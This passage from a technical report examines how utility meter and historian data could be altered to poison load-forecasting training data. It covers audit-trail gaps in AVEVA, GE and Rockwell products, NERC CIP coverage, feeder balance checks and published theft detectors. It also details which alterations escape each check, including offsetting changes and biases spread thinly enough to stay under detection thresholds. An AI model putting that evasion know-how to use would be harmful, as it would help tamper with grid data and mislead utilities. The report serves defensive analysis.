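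A utility can also audit only some of PI's internal databases. AVEVA's *EnableAudit tuning parameter* (2025) assigns a number to each database, and the administrator enters the sum of the numbers for those to be audited. One of AVEVA's examples is 131, the sum of 1 for tag configuration, 2 for the lists of text states (such as "open" and "closed") and 128 for the table that lets applications log in without a password. The number for archived values is 536,870,912. An auditor who asks only whether auditing is enabled would therefore be misled by a historian set to 131, which has auditing switched on but would not log the change from 150 to 159.

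An administrator could also switch auditing off, change some values and switch it back on. In *Track if auditing was turned off* (2022), a request on AVEVA's feedback site, customers ask for PI to record such interruptions. One customer starts every review of the audit trail by confirming that auditing has stayed on since the last review. Another wants the interruptions recorded in the audit trail itself, because PI removes its ordinary log messages after 30 days. AVEVA lists the request as "evaluating", and a customer was still asking for the feature in September 2025.

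The restarts may leave other traces, such as a Windows log entry or a short gap in the data. An investigator would have to find them before the logs expired and then rule out routine maintenance.

AVEVA's *PI AuditViewer* (2024) states that audit records "cannot be altered", which may be true for people who use the viewer. But PI keeps the records in files on the historian's own server, so someone with full control of that server might be able to delete or replace the files.

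One remedy is to copy audit records to another system. AVEVA's *PI Audit Reporter User & Administration Guide* (2026) describes an add-on that forwards audit records from several PI servers to a central application in near real time. Staff can attach comments explaining why they made a change. If different people administer the central application, an intruder who controls one historian can't erase the copies. However, the servers produce no audit records to forward while auditing is off.

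### AVEVA Historian's change log

AVEVA Historian, a separate product, has a modification tracking feature. A single setting from 1 to 7 determines whether it logs insertions, updates, deletions or some combination, according to AVEVA's *Turn modification tracking on/off* (2025). With a setting of 1, for example, the log includes values that someone adds by hand but not changes to existing ones. The setting applies to the whole system, so a utility can't track only its most important tables.

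The log records much less about changes to measurements than PI's does. AVEVA's *About Modification Tracking for Historical Data Changes* (2025) gives the example of a user who imports a file with 20 temperature readings. The log shows that the user inserted 20 values for that tag, but not what the values were. If someone edits values with a database command, the log also gives the earliest time stamp affected. If such an edit changed a feeder's reading from 398 to 376 amperes, an investigator could see that someone had updated one value for the feeder and the time stamp of that value, but not the old or new reading.

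AVEVA's 2023 page describes modification tracking as storing the old data, the new data and the user's name. This matches the later pages for configuration changes, such as a new limit for a tag, but not for measurements. The later pages are more specific and probably more reliable. According to the 2023 page, nobody can delete values from this historian's storage, so the original 398 may still be there even though the log doesn't show it.

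The user names in the log also don't always identify who made a change. For a database command, the log records the login, which may be a general account such as "dbo" that several administrators use. For an imported file, AVEVA's *v_ModTracking* (2025) explains that the log takes the name from the file. Whoever prepared the file chose that name, so it doesn't prove who imported the readings.

### GE's open default

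*Implementing Historian Security*, GE's older documentation for version 8.0 of its Historian, states that by default any valid operating-system account can read, write, change and delete archives, tags and data files until the customer restricts access. GE's documentation for version 9.1 says the same. With this default, if the server accepted every employee's Windows login, any employee could have deleted years of feeder measurements.

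The default was less open by 2024, but part of it remained. GE Vernova's *Proficy Historian Secure Deployment Guide* (2024) lists the names of the security groups that the software recognizes, including groups for reading data, writing data, managing tags and administering everything. If one of these groups doesn't exist in Windows, every authenticated user gets its rights. Without the administrators' group, for example, every authenticated user would be an administrator. GE Vernova supplies two scripts that create all the groups, initially with no members. A utility with a later release should check whether missing groups still have this effect.

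GE's audit options are also up to the customer. The historian logs a message each time someone in its "audited writers" group adds or changes a value, but logs no message for "unaudited writers". GE's *The Data Store Options Section* describes a setting that creates a log entry whenever someone overwrites an archived value. Another setting makes data read-only after a chosen number of hours. With a 72-hour limit, the historian rejects any value with a time stamp more than three days old. That would stop someone from rewriting last summer's peak, but also stop an engineer from filling a gap after a week-long communications failure.

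For an extra fee, customers can require an electronic signature. According to GE's *Historian Administrator*, users must then re-enter their name and password each time they change a value or a setting, and the audit trail records the person, the action and the time. This helps if someone leaves a computer unlocked, but not if an intruder has stolen the password. The edit records for meter data have the same limit.

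### False values that arrive as new data

All these features log changes people make inside the historian, but they don't cover a value that was already false when it arrived. AVEVA's *Audit Database overview for PI Data Archive* (2025) states that PI does not audit normal operations such as "interfaces adding data".

Volume is one good reason not to log every value a historian receives. A historian with 5,000 tags that each send a value every 10 seconds receives 43.2 million values a day. Logging each arrival would create a second archive as large as the first, and it would only confirm that the historian had received what it stored.

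Suppose someone gains access to the relay that measures the feeder's current. To match the feeder's 600-to-5 current transformer, the relay multiplies its input by 120. If the intruder sets the relay's ratio to 500-to-5, the relay multiplies by 100 and reports a current of 360 amperes as 300. From then on, every reading is a sixth too low. The historian stores the readings with a quality code of "good", and its audit trail has no entry for the change because nobody edited anything in the historian.

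The table lists several ways to alter the feeder's record and the evidence PI would keep of each, assuming the utility has turned on auditing for everything.

| Alteration | Evidence in PI |
|---|---|
| Someone edits 398 to 376 in the archive | Old value, new value, user name and S flag |
| Someone deletes 398 from the archive | An audit record of the deletion, but no flag |
| Someone changes the tag's settings in PI | An audit record of the configuration change |
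| Someone changes the ratio in the relay | None |
| Someone alters the reading on its way to PI | None |

The relay may log its own settings changes, and the network equipment may record an unusual connection. But these logs are in other systems, often run by another department, so an analyst preparing training data would rarely see them.

Readings loaded into the archive later can also go unlogged. Under the OPC Foundation's *4.4 Modification of Historical Data/Events*, part of the OPC standard, historians can record the original value, the person who changed it and an audit event for the edit. However, the standard doesn't require a modification record when a historian first receives past data in bulk from another source, such as a laboratory. A false reading inserted into one of the many gaps in a compressed archive could count as this kind of first insertion.

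In a reply in OPC Foundation's *OPC UA historical access read raw and modified values*, a moderator adds that a historian doesn't have to keep old values, although most do. An investigator therefore may not be able to recover the original reading, even from a historian that complies with the standard.

### Accounts that can write to the archive

Far more people need to read a historian than to change it. A team that trains a forecasting model, for example, needs only read access. Most legitimate writes come from programs, which run under service accounts.

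Accounts used by interface programs make an audit trail harder to interpret. An interface program has to reconnect after an overnight failure, when nobody is there to type a password. PI allows this through a "trust", which lets an application connect as a particular user without a name or password. If someone misuses such a connection to edit a value, the audit record will probably name the user assigned to the application rather than the person who made the edit.

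GE Vernova advises customers to give the collectors' service account a longer and more complex password than an employee's, since people rarely have to type it. If the installer leaves the account blank, the collectors run under the computer's built-in system account, which GE Vernova calls bad practice. It makes sense to put service accounts in the "unaudited writers" group, because logging their millions of values would be pointless. An employee in the same group could also write values without the audit trail recording them, so the group's membership is worth checking regularly.

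Old data collectors can force a utility to weaken its access controls. Since version 5.5, GE's historian has by default required both users and collectors to authenticate. A utility can turn this requirement off for collectors that are too old to meet it. GE Vernova warns that without any authentication, an attacker or malware with network access could compromise the integrity of the data.

AVEVA Historian users have to pass both Windows and database security. Earlier releases came with default database logins, and customers who upgrade must change the passwords for those logins, according to AVEVA's *About Security* (2025). A historian that nobody has upgraded for years may still have the default passwords.

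Permissions can also apply to individual tags. With GE's product, a utility could let engineers at one plant write to their own tags but only read another plant's. This would limit the damage someone could do with a stolen password, though members of the top administrators' group can still change every tag.

### Copies on the office network

Many utilities keep a second copy of their historian data on the office network. GE Vernova classifies this network as untrusted because of its email, web browsing and large number of users. The company recommends a buffer, called a demilitarized zone (DMZ), between the office and control networks so that no computer on one connects directly to a computer on the other.

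GE Vernova's simplest design has a single historian in the DMZ that serves everyone, but GE Vernova advises against it if operators rely on the historian. The most secure design has three historians, one in the control network, one in the DMZ and one in the office network, with data sent outward from each to the next. The more trusted side always opens the connection, which makes it harder for an intruder in the office network to reach the inner networks. ABB's *Cyber security Development* describes a similar chain for another product, from collection computers in an isolated automation network to a plant system and then a company-wide one.

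Analysts are most likely to take a training extract from the office copy, which is also the copy that the most people can reach. Operators don't depend on it, so they would have no reason to notice a change there. GE Vernova's guide considers the case where an intruder takes over the outer historian and requests data it shouldn't have, and treats this as a threat to confidentiality but not to the integrity of the control system. That is reasonable for the people who run the grid, but a model trained on the office copy depends on that copy's integrity.

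The data could also change in transit. According to GE Vernova, traffic between collectors and historians, or between historians, has no built-in encryption and no authentication to detect altered values. Customers can add both with IPsec, a security protocol included in Windows. GE Vernova considers the risk small inside the control network and greater between the DMZ and the office network, the last connection the data crosses before reaching the copy that analysts use.

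Utilities can check for tampering by comparing separate copies of the data. If the office historian returns 376 amperes for a certain minute and the control network's historian returns 398, somebody may have altered one of them, or the two may compress the tag differently. The comparison can't find a reading that was false when it left the substation, because every copy then contains the same false value. Mirrored servers, which keep identical data so that one can replace the other after a failure, are less useful for this comparison because, as GE Vernova notes, an attack on the main system is likely to work on its backup too.

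### Which historians the NERC standards cover

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the main mandatory cybersecurity rules for the US high-voltage grid, which NERC calls the bulk electric system (BES). They classify equipment by what it does, so the same historian software can fall under strict rules at one site and none at another.

The central category, "BES Cyber Asset", covers any device whose loss, failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes of when the device was needed. NERC's *CIP-002-5.1 Standard Application Guide* explains that having a backup doesn't exempt a device, since an attack that disables one could disable both. Energy Central's *What assets should be covered in "Cloud CIP"?* says historians usually fall outside the category because people use them to review events afterward, not to control the grid in real time. This is a commentator's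 reading, not a NERC ruling.

A historian can still come under the standards if it shares a protected network with BES Cyber Assets. It may then be a "Protected Cyber Asset", a category for less essential equipment that an intruder could use to reach those assets.

| Historian | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Operators need it for decisions within 15 minutes | BES Cyber Asset |
| It only stores data, but inside the control center's protected network | Protected Cyber Asset |
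| It is a copy on the office network | Usually neither |
| It serves only local distribution feeders | Usually outside the standards |

The last two rows matter most for machine learning, because they cover the office copies that analysts query and the feeder data that local load forecasts use.

For a historian inside a protected network at an important site, CIP-005 requires remote users to connect through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication. CIP-007 also requires the utility to control accounts, change default passwords, and log successful logins, failed logins and malicious software. Control centers must keep these logs for at least 90 days, and the most important ones must review a summary or sample every 15 days.

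CIP-007's list of events doesn't include changes to stored measurements, so a utility could probably comply even if PI's own audit trail was off. It would know that jsmith had logged in on a certain morning, but not that jsmith had changed a value from 150 to 159. If the utility trains a forecasting model on three years of data, the 90-day retention period also means that login records for most of those years may no longer exist. AVEVA lists the CIP standards as ones its audit add-on supports, but this doesn't mean that the standards require the add-on.

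In September 2025, FERC directed NERC in Order No. 912 to address gaps in its supplier security rules, including whether those rules should apply to Protected Cyber Assets, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). This could affect how utilities buy historian software for their control centers.

In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards, which make it easier to run several virtual computers on one machine. They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). On the same day, FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for low-impact systems, the least critical systems the standards cover.

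The current definitions assume physical devices that the utility can identify, so it is unclear how they apply to historians in the cloud. The Energy Central proposal would create a separate category for cloud services, such as a cloud historian, that inform engineers' decisions without controlling anything. Its rationale is that false data fed into such a service could lead an engineer to open a circuit breaker needlessly. The same concern applies to a model trained on false data, which the proposal doesn't cover.

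NIST's guide to securing control systems, SP 800-82, covers more kinds of equipment than the CIP standards, including local distribution systems, but it is voluntary for utilities. It recommends separating control and office networks, giving users only the access they need, and collecting and reviewing logs. A utility that follows it closely has good reason to turn on its historian's audit trail, but still has to decide which tags and changes to log.

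### Software flaws reported in 2025 and 2026

Access controls only work if the software enforces them correctly. On June 12, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) published ten notices about industrial products, including three for products in the PI family.

CISA's *AVEVA PI Data Archive* (2025) reported that a logged-in user could shut down parts of the PI historian, and that the crash could destroy recent values not yet written to the archive. In February 2026, AVEVA's *PI Data Archive* (2026) reported another flaw that let someone crash the main services remotely without logging in. AVEVA found both problems itself and released updates. In August 2025, CISA's *AVEVA PI Integrator* (2025) warned of flaws in a related product that could expose sensitive information.

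These flaws threaten the availability of the data more than its accuracy, because a crash doesn't let anyone write false values. They can still affect a model, because if a crash destroys the readings from a feeder's evening peak, that peak will be missing from the training data.

A flaw in Rockwell Automation's FactoryTalk Historian posed a more serious threat to data integrity. Rockwell Automation's *Historian SE* (2026) explains that an attacker without a valid password could obtain the digital token that the system gives a user after login. Any edit made with this token would probably appear in the audit trail under that user's name. The company found the flaw during its own testing and fixed it in version 12. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10, while CISA's *Rockwell Automation FactoryTalk Historian Site Edition* (2026) gives 7.7 on the same scale and classes the attack as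 highly complex.

CISA's notice also lists the June 2025 PI flaws as affecting FactoryTalk Historian, a year after AVEVA's customers learned of them. A utility that tracked only notices naming its own product might not have known about the flaws until then. Installing updates can still take time after a notice appears, because the utility has to test them first. GE Vernova's sample schedule has monthly updates for historians in the office network and the DMZ, but quarterly updates for those in the control network.

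When CISA published these notices, it knew of no public exploitation of either the June 2025 PI archive flaws or the FactoryTalk flaws. The lack of reports is better evidence about crashes, which people notice, than about altered values. If an intruder had changed a few old readings in a historian with auditing switched off, the utility might not have noticed anything to report.

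## Checks against independent meters and statistical detectors

An audit trail can't show whether a reading was already false when it arrived. To check, a utility can compare the reading with a measurement that anyone who might have falsified it doesn't control. A second meter gives better evidence than the register in the same device. Where there is no second meter, a statistical detector can compare the reading with the customer's past usage or with other customers' readings.

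### Two meters at one connection

Some power plants and large consumers in Ontario's wholesale market have a main and an alternate meter at the same connection. The Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), which runs the market, collects data from both. Under the IESO's *Market Rules Chapter 9 Settlements and Billing* (2012), the operator's software tests each meter's clock, alarms and other data, then compares the two sets of readings.

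If the main meter passes the tests, the IESO uses its readings for settlement. If the main meter fails and the alternate passes, the software substitutes the alternate's readings and flags them. The company that maintains the meters must then explain the cause in writing and support any correction with documents that the IESO can audit. Each change to a reading raises its version number, according to IESO's *Metering Data Processing* (2021), so a reading at version 3 has changed twice.

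If both meters fail for an hour or more, the software bases its estimate on the three most recent comparable days, using the highest value for a consumer and the lowest for a generator. If a factory used 10, 11 and 14 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the same hour on those days, the estimate is 14 MWh. This keeps companies from profiting from a broken meter, but the estimate is 20% above the three-day average and probably above actual demand, which would bias a forecasting model trained on it upward. Ontario's rules also allow estimates based on earlier estimates, which California forbids.

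Sites with a single meter cannot be checked against another. If their readings fail validation, the IESO flags them but still uses them until someone resolves the problem.

Two meters are less independent if the same people maintain them or if they share equipment. In Ontario, one company maintains both, and according to the 2021 manual, the company or its customer supplies some of the criteria for validating the data. Someone with that company's access might be able to change both meters. If the two meters share a current transformer, a wrong transformer ratio would make both wrong by the same amount.

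Some of these details may have changed, because Ontario launched a redesigned market on May 1, 2025, according to Energy Regulation Quarterly.

### The feeder balance check

For houses, the independent measurement may come from a meter on the feeder that supplies them. For each interval $t$, the utility can calculate the gap

$$G(t) = F(t) - \sum_c x_c(t) - L(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the feeder meter's reading, $x_c(t)$ is the reading reported for customer $c$, and $L(t)$ is the loss. If every value is right, the gap is zero. In practice the check needs a tolerance, because utilities calculate the losses from the specifications of their equipment instead of measuring them. If the feeder reading comes from a compressed historian, interpolation adds another error.

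Suppose a feeder supplies four houses, and the utility accepts a gap of up to 0.3 kWh an hour. The table shows the hour from 18:00 to 19:00 when all the readings are true, when one is false, and when two are false but their errors offset each other.

| | True readings (kWh) | House A 1.2 too low | House A 1.2 too low, house C 1.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| House B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
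| House C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| House D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calculated losses | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Feeder meter | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Gap | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The failed check shows that 1.2 kWh is missing but not which house it belongs to. In the last column, the check passes even though the customer in house C pays for house A's electricity, and that customer is the only person likely to notice.

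The length of the interval matters too. If someone moves 1.2 kWh of house A's usage from 18:00 to 2:00, the gap is 1.2 kWh at 18:00 and −1.2 kWh at 2:00. An hourly check fails in both hours, but a check on the daily totals passes. A utility that runs the check only to find theft might reasonably use daily or monthly totals, and would miss this change.

### Finding the false reading

*F-DETA*, a University of Illinois study by Krishna, Lee and colleagues, describes how to narrow the search for electricity theft. If a utility has meters at several levels of its network, it starts at the substation and follows the failed checks down to the lowest meter that shows a gap. It then needs to inspect only the few customers below that meter. Where there are no such meters, a technician can take a portable one from branch to branch. A portable meter can help find theft that is still going on, but it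 can't show whether someone altered earlier readings.

*Inference of Tampered Smart Meters with Validations from Feeder-Level Power Injections* (Tang, Ten and Schneider, 2019) proposes a way to search for tampered meters without installing more meters. The utility switches groups of customers from one feeder to another and watches which feeder's gap between supplied and metered power changes. The paper demonstrates the method on a hypothetical network of two feeders and six load points. Because switching is costly and complicated, the search starts only when the gap exceeds 20% of normal consumption.

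A threshold that high can let substantial data poisoning go undetected. The poisoning example at the start of this report lowers the evening load of 1,000 homes by 400 kW. If each home actually uses 12.1 kWh in those four hours, the true load is about 3,000 kW and the gap is 13%, which is large for a forecast but too small to start the search.

The check also depends on the feeder meter being right, so an attacker who can change that meter's readings too can hide the discrepancy. Krishna and colleagues point out that the attacker may have to change several meters, since every balance meter between the attacker's house and the substation has to agree. The network models they had used before had between 5 and 135 levels. They assume the utility can trust only the meter at the substation, which may have its own protected connection to the control center.

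### How many transformers have meters

It is unclear how many utilities measure energy at each neighborhood transformer. Krishna and colleagues mention that BC Hydro, British Columbia's utility, put meters at "key nodes" of its network, which suggests it metered selected places rather than every transformer. Cost is the usual obstacle. Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *EnThM*, still call a recent theft-detection design with two sets of meters impractical because of its cost.

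A utility with a meter only at the substation can still run the check, but much less precisely. If a substation supplies 10,000 homes that use 3 kW each, an error in the calculated losses equal to 1% of the load is 300 kW, enough to hide a change of 300 watts (W) in each of 1,000 homes. For a transformer that supplies 10 such homes, the same 1% is only 300 W in total.

### Unaccounted-for energy

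Electricity markets make a similar comparison for a whole utility area. They subtract customers' metered usage and estimated losses from the energy that enters the area, and call the remainder unaccounted-for energy. It comes from theft, meter errors, bad estimates and errors in the loss calculation. Markets have to charge someone for this energy in settlement, and they commonly divide it among suppliers in proportion to their customers' usage.

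Suppose an area takes in 10,000 MWh in a day. Customers' meters record 9,450 MWh and losses are 500 MWh, so 50 MWh, or 0.5%, is unaccounted for. The poisoning example removes 1.6 MWh from the evening readings. If the area uses 2,000 MWh during those hours, the change is 0.08% of evening use, which is far too little to stand out, and the daily figure doesn't change.

A large remainder that persists for months is still a useful warning, but once the market has divided its cost among many companies, each has less reason to pay for an investigation.

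### Seven kinds of theft

Krishna and colleagues start from a definition. A customer steals if

$$\sum_t \lambda(t)\,[D(t) - D'(t)] > 0$$

where $D(t)$ is what the customer really used in interval $t$, $D'(t)$ is what the utility's records show and $\lambda(t)$ is the price. It follows that the thief must under-report in at least one interval. To pass a balance check in that interval, they must also over-report for at least one neighbor. The study assumes that the thief can already change readings and doesn't consider how they gained access.

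These conditions lead to seven classes of attack.

| Class | What the thief does | Does a balance check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Uses extra electricity that the meter doesn't report | Yes |
| 2A | Uses the normal amount and reports less | Yes |
| 3A | Reports usage from expensive hours as usage in cheap ones | Yes |
| 1B, 2B, 3B | Does the same as in 1A, 2A or 3A, and raises neighbors' readings to match | No |
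| 4B | Sends a false high price to a neighbor's automatic controls and uses the electricity the neighbor saves, while the neighbor's reported usage stays up | No |

Most theft today belongs to class 1A, usually through an illegal connection to the power line. The thief's reported readings look normal, so no analysis of them can find the theft, but a balance check can. In class 4B, the victim may be pleased with the bill because it is lower than the false high price led them to expect, even though it includes electricity that the thief used.

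Class 3A is the closest to the poisoning example, but it only pays if the price varies during the day.

### A detector for unusual weeks

Krishna and colleagues used statistical methods to look for attacks that pass a balance check. Their data came from a smart-meter trial in Ireland and consisted of half-hourly readings from 500 customers, at least 404 of them households, over up to 74 weeks. They used the first 60 weeks as history and the last 14 as test data, into which they inserted false readings.

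An older detector forecasts each reading from the previous ones and raises an alarm if the reported value falls outside the forecast's confidence interval. A thief who builds the same model can report values just inside the limits. If the utility also checks the average and variance of the readings, the thief can choose random values that satisfy those checks. The false readings then shift the limits for later forecasts.

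The new detector looks at a whole week at once. It sorts the customer's historical readings into 10 size ranges, or bins, and calculates the share in each. It does the same for the new week's 336 readings and measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$K = \sum_{j} p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the new week's share in bin $j$ and $q_j$ is the historical share. Suppose there are only three bins, and a customer's readings are normally 60% low, 30% medium and 10% high. In a new week, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Then $K = 0.3\log_2 0.5 + 0.3\log_2 1 + 0.4\log_2 4 = -0.3 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.5$. An identical week would give 0.

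The detector flags a week if its $K$ is higher than in 95% of the customer's historical weeks, or 90% in a stricter version. For one customer in the study, the 95% limit was 0.144, and a week of false readings scored 0.765.

The table gives the percentage of customers for whom each detector succeeded. For class 1B, the readings belong to the neighbor who pays for the stolen electricity. The study didn't test class 4B.

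| Detector | Class 1B | Classes 2A and 2B | Classes 3A and 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forecast limits, average and variance | 0.6% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Divergence, 95% limit | 90.3% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| Divergence, 90% limit | 88.9% | 83.6% | 79.8% |

With the 95% limit, the most that a thief could take from all 500 customers in a week through class 1B fell by 94.8%, from 79,325 kWh to 4,129 kWh.

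Krishna and colleagues counted the detector as having failed for a customer if it missed the attack or raised a false alarm on normal readings. This demanding standard explains why the stricter limit did slightly worse on class 1B. They don't separately report the false alarm rate, which a utility would need. By design, 5% of a customer's historical weeks exceed the 95% limit. If future weeks are similar, a utility with 1 million customers would get about 50,000 false alarms a week, seven times the number of validation exceptions in the earlier staffing example. They suggest using weather, holidays and special events to explain some of the alarms before anyone investigates.

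### Attacks on many meters at once

A thief usually changes one meter or a few. Bhattacharjee, Madhavarapu and colleagues, in *Attack Context Embedded Data Driven Trust Diagnostics in Smart Metering Infrastructure*, consider organized attackers, such as criminals, business rivals or utility insiders, who control many. They divide the false readings by direction:

- Additive: the attacker raises the readings.
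- Deductive: the attacker lowers them.
- Camouflage: the attacker raises half of the controlled meters and lowers the other half by the same amount.
- Conflict: separate attackers raise and lower readings without coordinating, so the changes don't cancel.

The attacker can also falsify readings only at certain hours or stop readings from arriving. Someone who controls a neighborhood's data gateway can add the largest false amounts to the smallest readings, which avoids conspicuous peaks.

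Unusually, Bhattacharjee and colleagues name manipulating demand-forecast models as a possible aim of an attack. They expect attackers with this aim to make smaller changes than thieves do, because the attack has to go unnoticed for a long time.

The detector compares the ordinary average of meter readings with their harmonic mean, because false data affects the two differently. If two houses each use 2 kWh, both averages are 2. If an attacker changes the readings to 3 and 1, the ordinary average is still 2, but the harmonic mean falls to $2/(1/3 + 1/1) = 1.5$. The gap between the averages can reveal a camouflage attack, which leaves the total unchanged. In data from Texas, this gap stayed fairly stable all year, while average usage rose and fell. After an alarm, the detector scores each meter to find the altered ones.

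The detector works well for large changes. In a test with 800 Texas homes, the researchers raised the readings of half the meters. With an average increase of 400 W, the detector missed 22% of the altered meters and wrongly flagged 2% of the unaltered ones. At 300 W, it missed 39%. Changes below about 290 to 350 W are hard to find because they are smaller than the normal differences between homes.

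The study also estimates how much an attacker could change readings without setting off the area-wide alarm. An attacker who controls 20% of the meters could add about 380 W to each, raising the average reading from 576 W to 652 W, or 13%. With 60% of the meters, the limit drops to 300 W each, but the average rises by 31%. The meter-by-meter scores might still expose many of the altered meters, but even a fraction of these changes would badly distort a forecast.

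### A detector from 2026

Banerjee and colleagues designed EnThM to be simple enough to run every time a meter sends a reading. They call it hierarchical because each level of the network checks the data from the level below. EnThM calculates upper and lower limits from recent readings and those of a year earlier, then rejects any reading outside them. It doesn't compare the sum of the customers' meters with another measurement.

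The paper reports that the detector caught 99.88% of forged values, with false alarms on 0.25% of normal ones. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the data were about 2 million current readings from one household, and the 500 forged values came from a data set about attacks on transmission lines. In the paper's worked example, the forged value is 25 amperes, well outside the limits of 2.1 and 15.5. A reading changed from 12 amperes to 6 would pass because it would still be within those limits.

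The reported figures are also inconsistent. Overall accuracy must lie between the detection rate of 99.88% and the 99.75% of normal values that pass, but the paper reports 99.61%. If the false alarm rate applied to all 2 million readings, there would be about 5,200 false alarms for 500 forgeries.

### Documented tampering

The best-known case of smart-meter tampering is from Puerto Rico. According to Krishna and colleagues, the FBI's Cyber Intelligence Section reported in 2010 that meters there were recording too little consumption, which cost the utility an estimated $400 million a year.

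They also cite a 2014 BBC News report as evidence of hacked meters in Spain. The report describes security researchers who had found a way to make the meters under-report usage, so it shows that the meters were vulnerable, not that customers had exploited the weakness. Neither case involved an attempt to mislead a model.

### From theft to poisoning

Poisoning a forecast's training data is in one respect easier to detect than theft. A forecast for one feeder is usually trained on the sum of its customers' readings. A thief can evade the balance check by raising a neighbor's readings to offset the under-reported use, which leaves the sum correct and the forecast unharmed. An attacker who wants to bias the forecast has to change the sum, and an hourly check against a trustworthy feeder meter will reveal the change if it exceeds the tolerance.

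This advantage disappears if the meter covers a larger area than the model. Suppose a substation has one balance meter and two feeders, each with its own forecast. An attacker lowers the evening readings on the first feeder by 400 kW and raises them on the second by the same amount. The readings still pass the balance check, but the first feeder's forecast comes out too low and the second's too high. Offsetting changes can also harm models trained on individual customers' readings, such as theft detectors.

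The statistical detectors transfer less well. The size ranges in Krishna and colleagues' detector contain no information about time, so exchanging a high evening reading for a low night one doesn't change them. To catch class 3 attacks, they had to compare expensive hours and cheap hours separately. In their Irish tariff, the expensive period ran from 9:00 to midnight, so exchanging the readings for 18:00 and 23:00, both in that period, changes neither set of size ranges nor the bill. Krishna and colleagues didn't worry much about class 3 attacks because the most a customer could gain from an undetected one was $14.30 a week, but that gain is irrelevant to someone who wants to flatten the evening peak in a model's training data.

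Some detectors assume that people falsify readings to save money. Higgins, Stephen and Wallom (2023), in *Incentive-weighted Anomaly Detection for False Data Injection Attacks*, compared British businesses' readings with those of similar businesses. To reduce false alarms, they multiplied a score for unusual readings by a score for how much money the change would save. The method clearly flagged a false profile that took advantage of cheap hours. It was less effective on a meter that reported only zeros, because that profile had no clear connection with the price. A poisoned profile that saves nobody money might get a low score for the same reason.

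Poisoners can also make smaller changes to more meters. A thief has to lower particular bills by enough to be worth the risk, but a feeder forecast depends only on the total load. Lowering the readings of 2,000 homes by 200 W each has the same effect on the forecast as lowering those of 1,000 homes by 400 W each, and 200 W is well below the change that Bhattacharjee and colleagues could reliably detect.

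## Which deliberate alterations the existing checks would catch

VEE flags a reading that is far too high for its day, interval data that don't match the register, and a month that differs sharply from the same month last year. A deliberate change that produces none of these will pass. Whether a change passes depends on its type and on where someone makes it.

### Coverage at each alteration point

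The table below covers four kinds of change: isolated large changes to a few intervals, a modest bias that raises or lowers a share of the intervals by, say, 20%, energy moved between hours without changing the total, and a slow bias that grows over several years. The rows for points 4 and 6 show what happens when someone makes any of these changes after VEE or in the training extract.

"Yes" means that a check flags the data and an employee has to deal with it, even if nobody recognizes an attack. The table assumes that the utility uses California's 1999 checks and compares the intervals with the register every month. An alteration at point 1 changes the register along with the intervals, whereas a true register reading still reaches the MDM if the alteration is at point 2 or 3.

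Author's analysis of the published rules, not a test result:

| Alteration point | Isolated large changes | Modest bias | Energy moved between hours | Slow bias | Hourly balance check, if the utility runs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meter | Sometimes (spike check) | No | No | No | Yes, above its tolerance |
| 2. Communications path | Usually (sum and spike checks) | Yes (sum check) | No | Yes (sum check) | Yes, above its tolerance |
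| 3. Head-end before VEE | Usually (sum and spike checks) | Yes (sum check) | No | Yes (sum check) | Yes, above its tolerance |
| 4. MDM after VEE | Sometimes (rules for manual entries) | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Only if it uses final data |
| 5. Historian | Only outside the tag's range | No | No | Only outside the tag's range | Shows a mismatch with the meters |
| 6. Training extract | No | No | No | No | Only if the modelers repeat it |

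Outcomes vary most at point 3. Someone who controls the head-end might also change the register readings it passes on, and the sum check would then not detect the alteration. The head-end's raw copy does not go through VEE.

Edits at points 4 and 5 may leave an entry in an audit trail. The entry helps an investigator who already suspects something, but it doesn't flag the edit.

### Isolated large changes

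VEE is best at catching these, especially when they raise a reading. In the earlier household example, two of the three tenfold errors failed at least one check, and the one in a night interval passed.

A false low value passes the checks more easily than a false high one, because the spike check has no lower limit. Suppose someone changes the house's highest reading of the day from 1.10 kWh to 0.10 kWh. The intervals now add up to 29.3 kWh, and the register shows 31 kWh. The difference of 1.7 kWh is within the limit of 2 kWh, so the day passes validation with its true peak missing.

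When VEE flags an isolated change, the agent usually rereads the meter or replaces the value with an estimate. A plausible number then replaces the extreme one in the training data, so little of the attacker's change remains.

### One customer with a 6% bias

Suppose a small factory uses 1,000 kWh a day. Its meter multiplier is 40, so the sum check allows a difference of 80 kWh. Someone between the meter and the MDM raises 30% of its interval readings by 20%, and the altered intervals are spread evenly over high and low usage. Recorded usage goes up by $0.30 \times 0.20 = 6\%$, to 1,060 kWh a day, while the register stays correct. If the factory's real usage is the same as a year ago, the checks give these results:

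| Check | Difference | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High/low usage, California | 6% | 50% | Passes |
| High/low usage, Uniform Business Practices | 6% | 25% | Passes |
| Sum check on one day | 60 kWh | 80 kWh | Passes |
| Sum check on 30 days | 1,800 kWh | 80 kWh | Fails |
| Sum check on one day with Lubbock's 1% limit | 60 kWh | 10 kWh | Fails |

The altered day will probably pass the spike check too. Raising the highest interval by 20% increases its ratio to the third-highest by at most 20%, so the day fails only if that ratio was already above 2.33.

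As in the household example, a small daily error shows up only when the agent adds up a longer period, so an agent who checks only single days would miss it. The CPUC lets the agent run the sum check while collecting the data or at any time before publishing it.

A failed monthly check doesn't guarantee that the true readings will be restored. Rereading the meter may recover them. If it doesn't, and a technician finds nothing wrong with the meter, the agent may still mark the false readings as verified. If the agent estimates the data instead, scaling the estimates to match the register would remove the extra 1,800 kWh.

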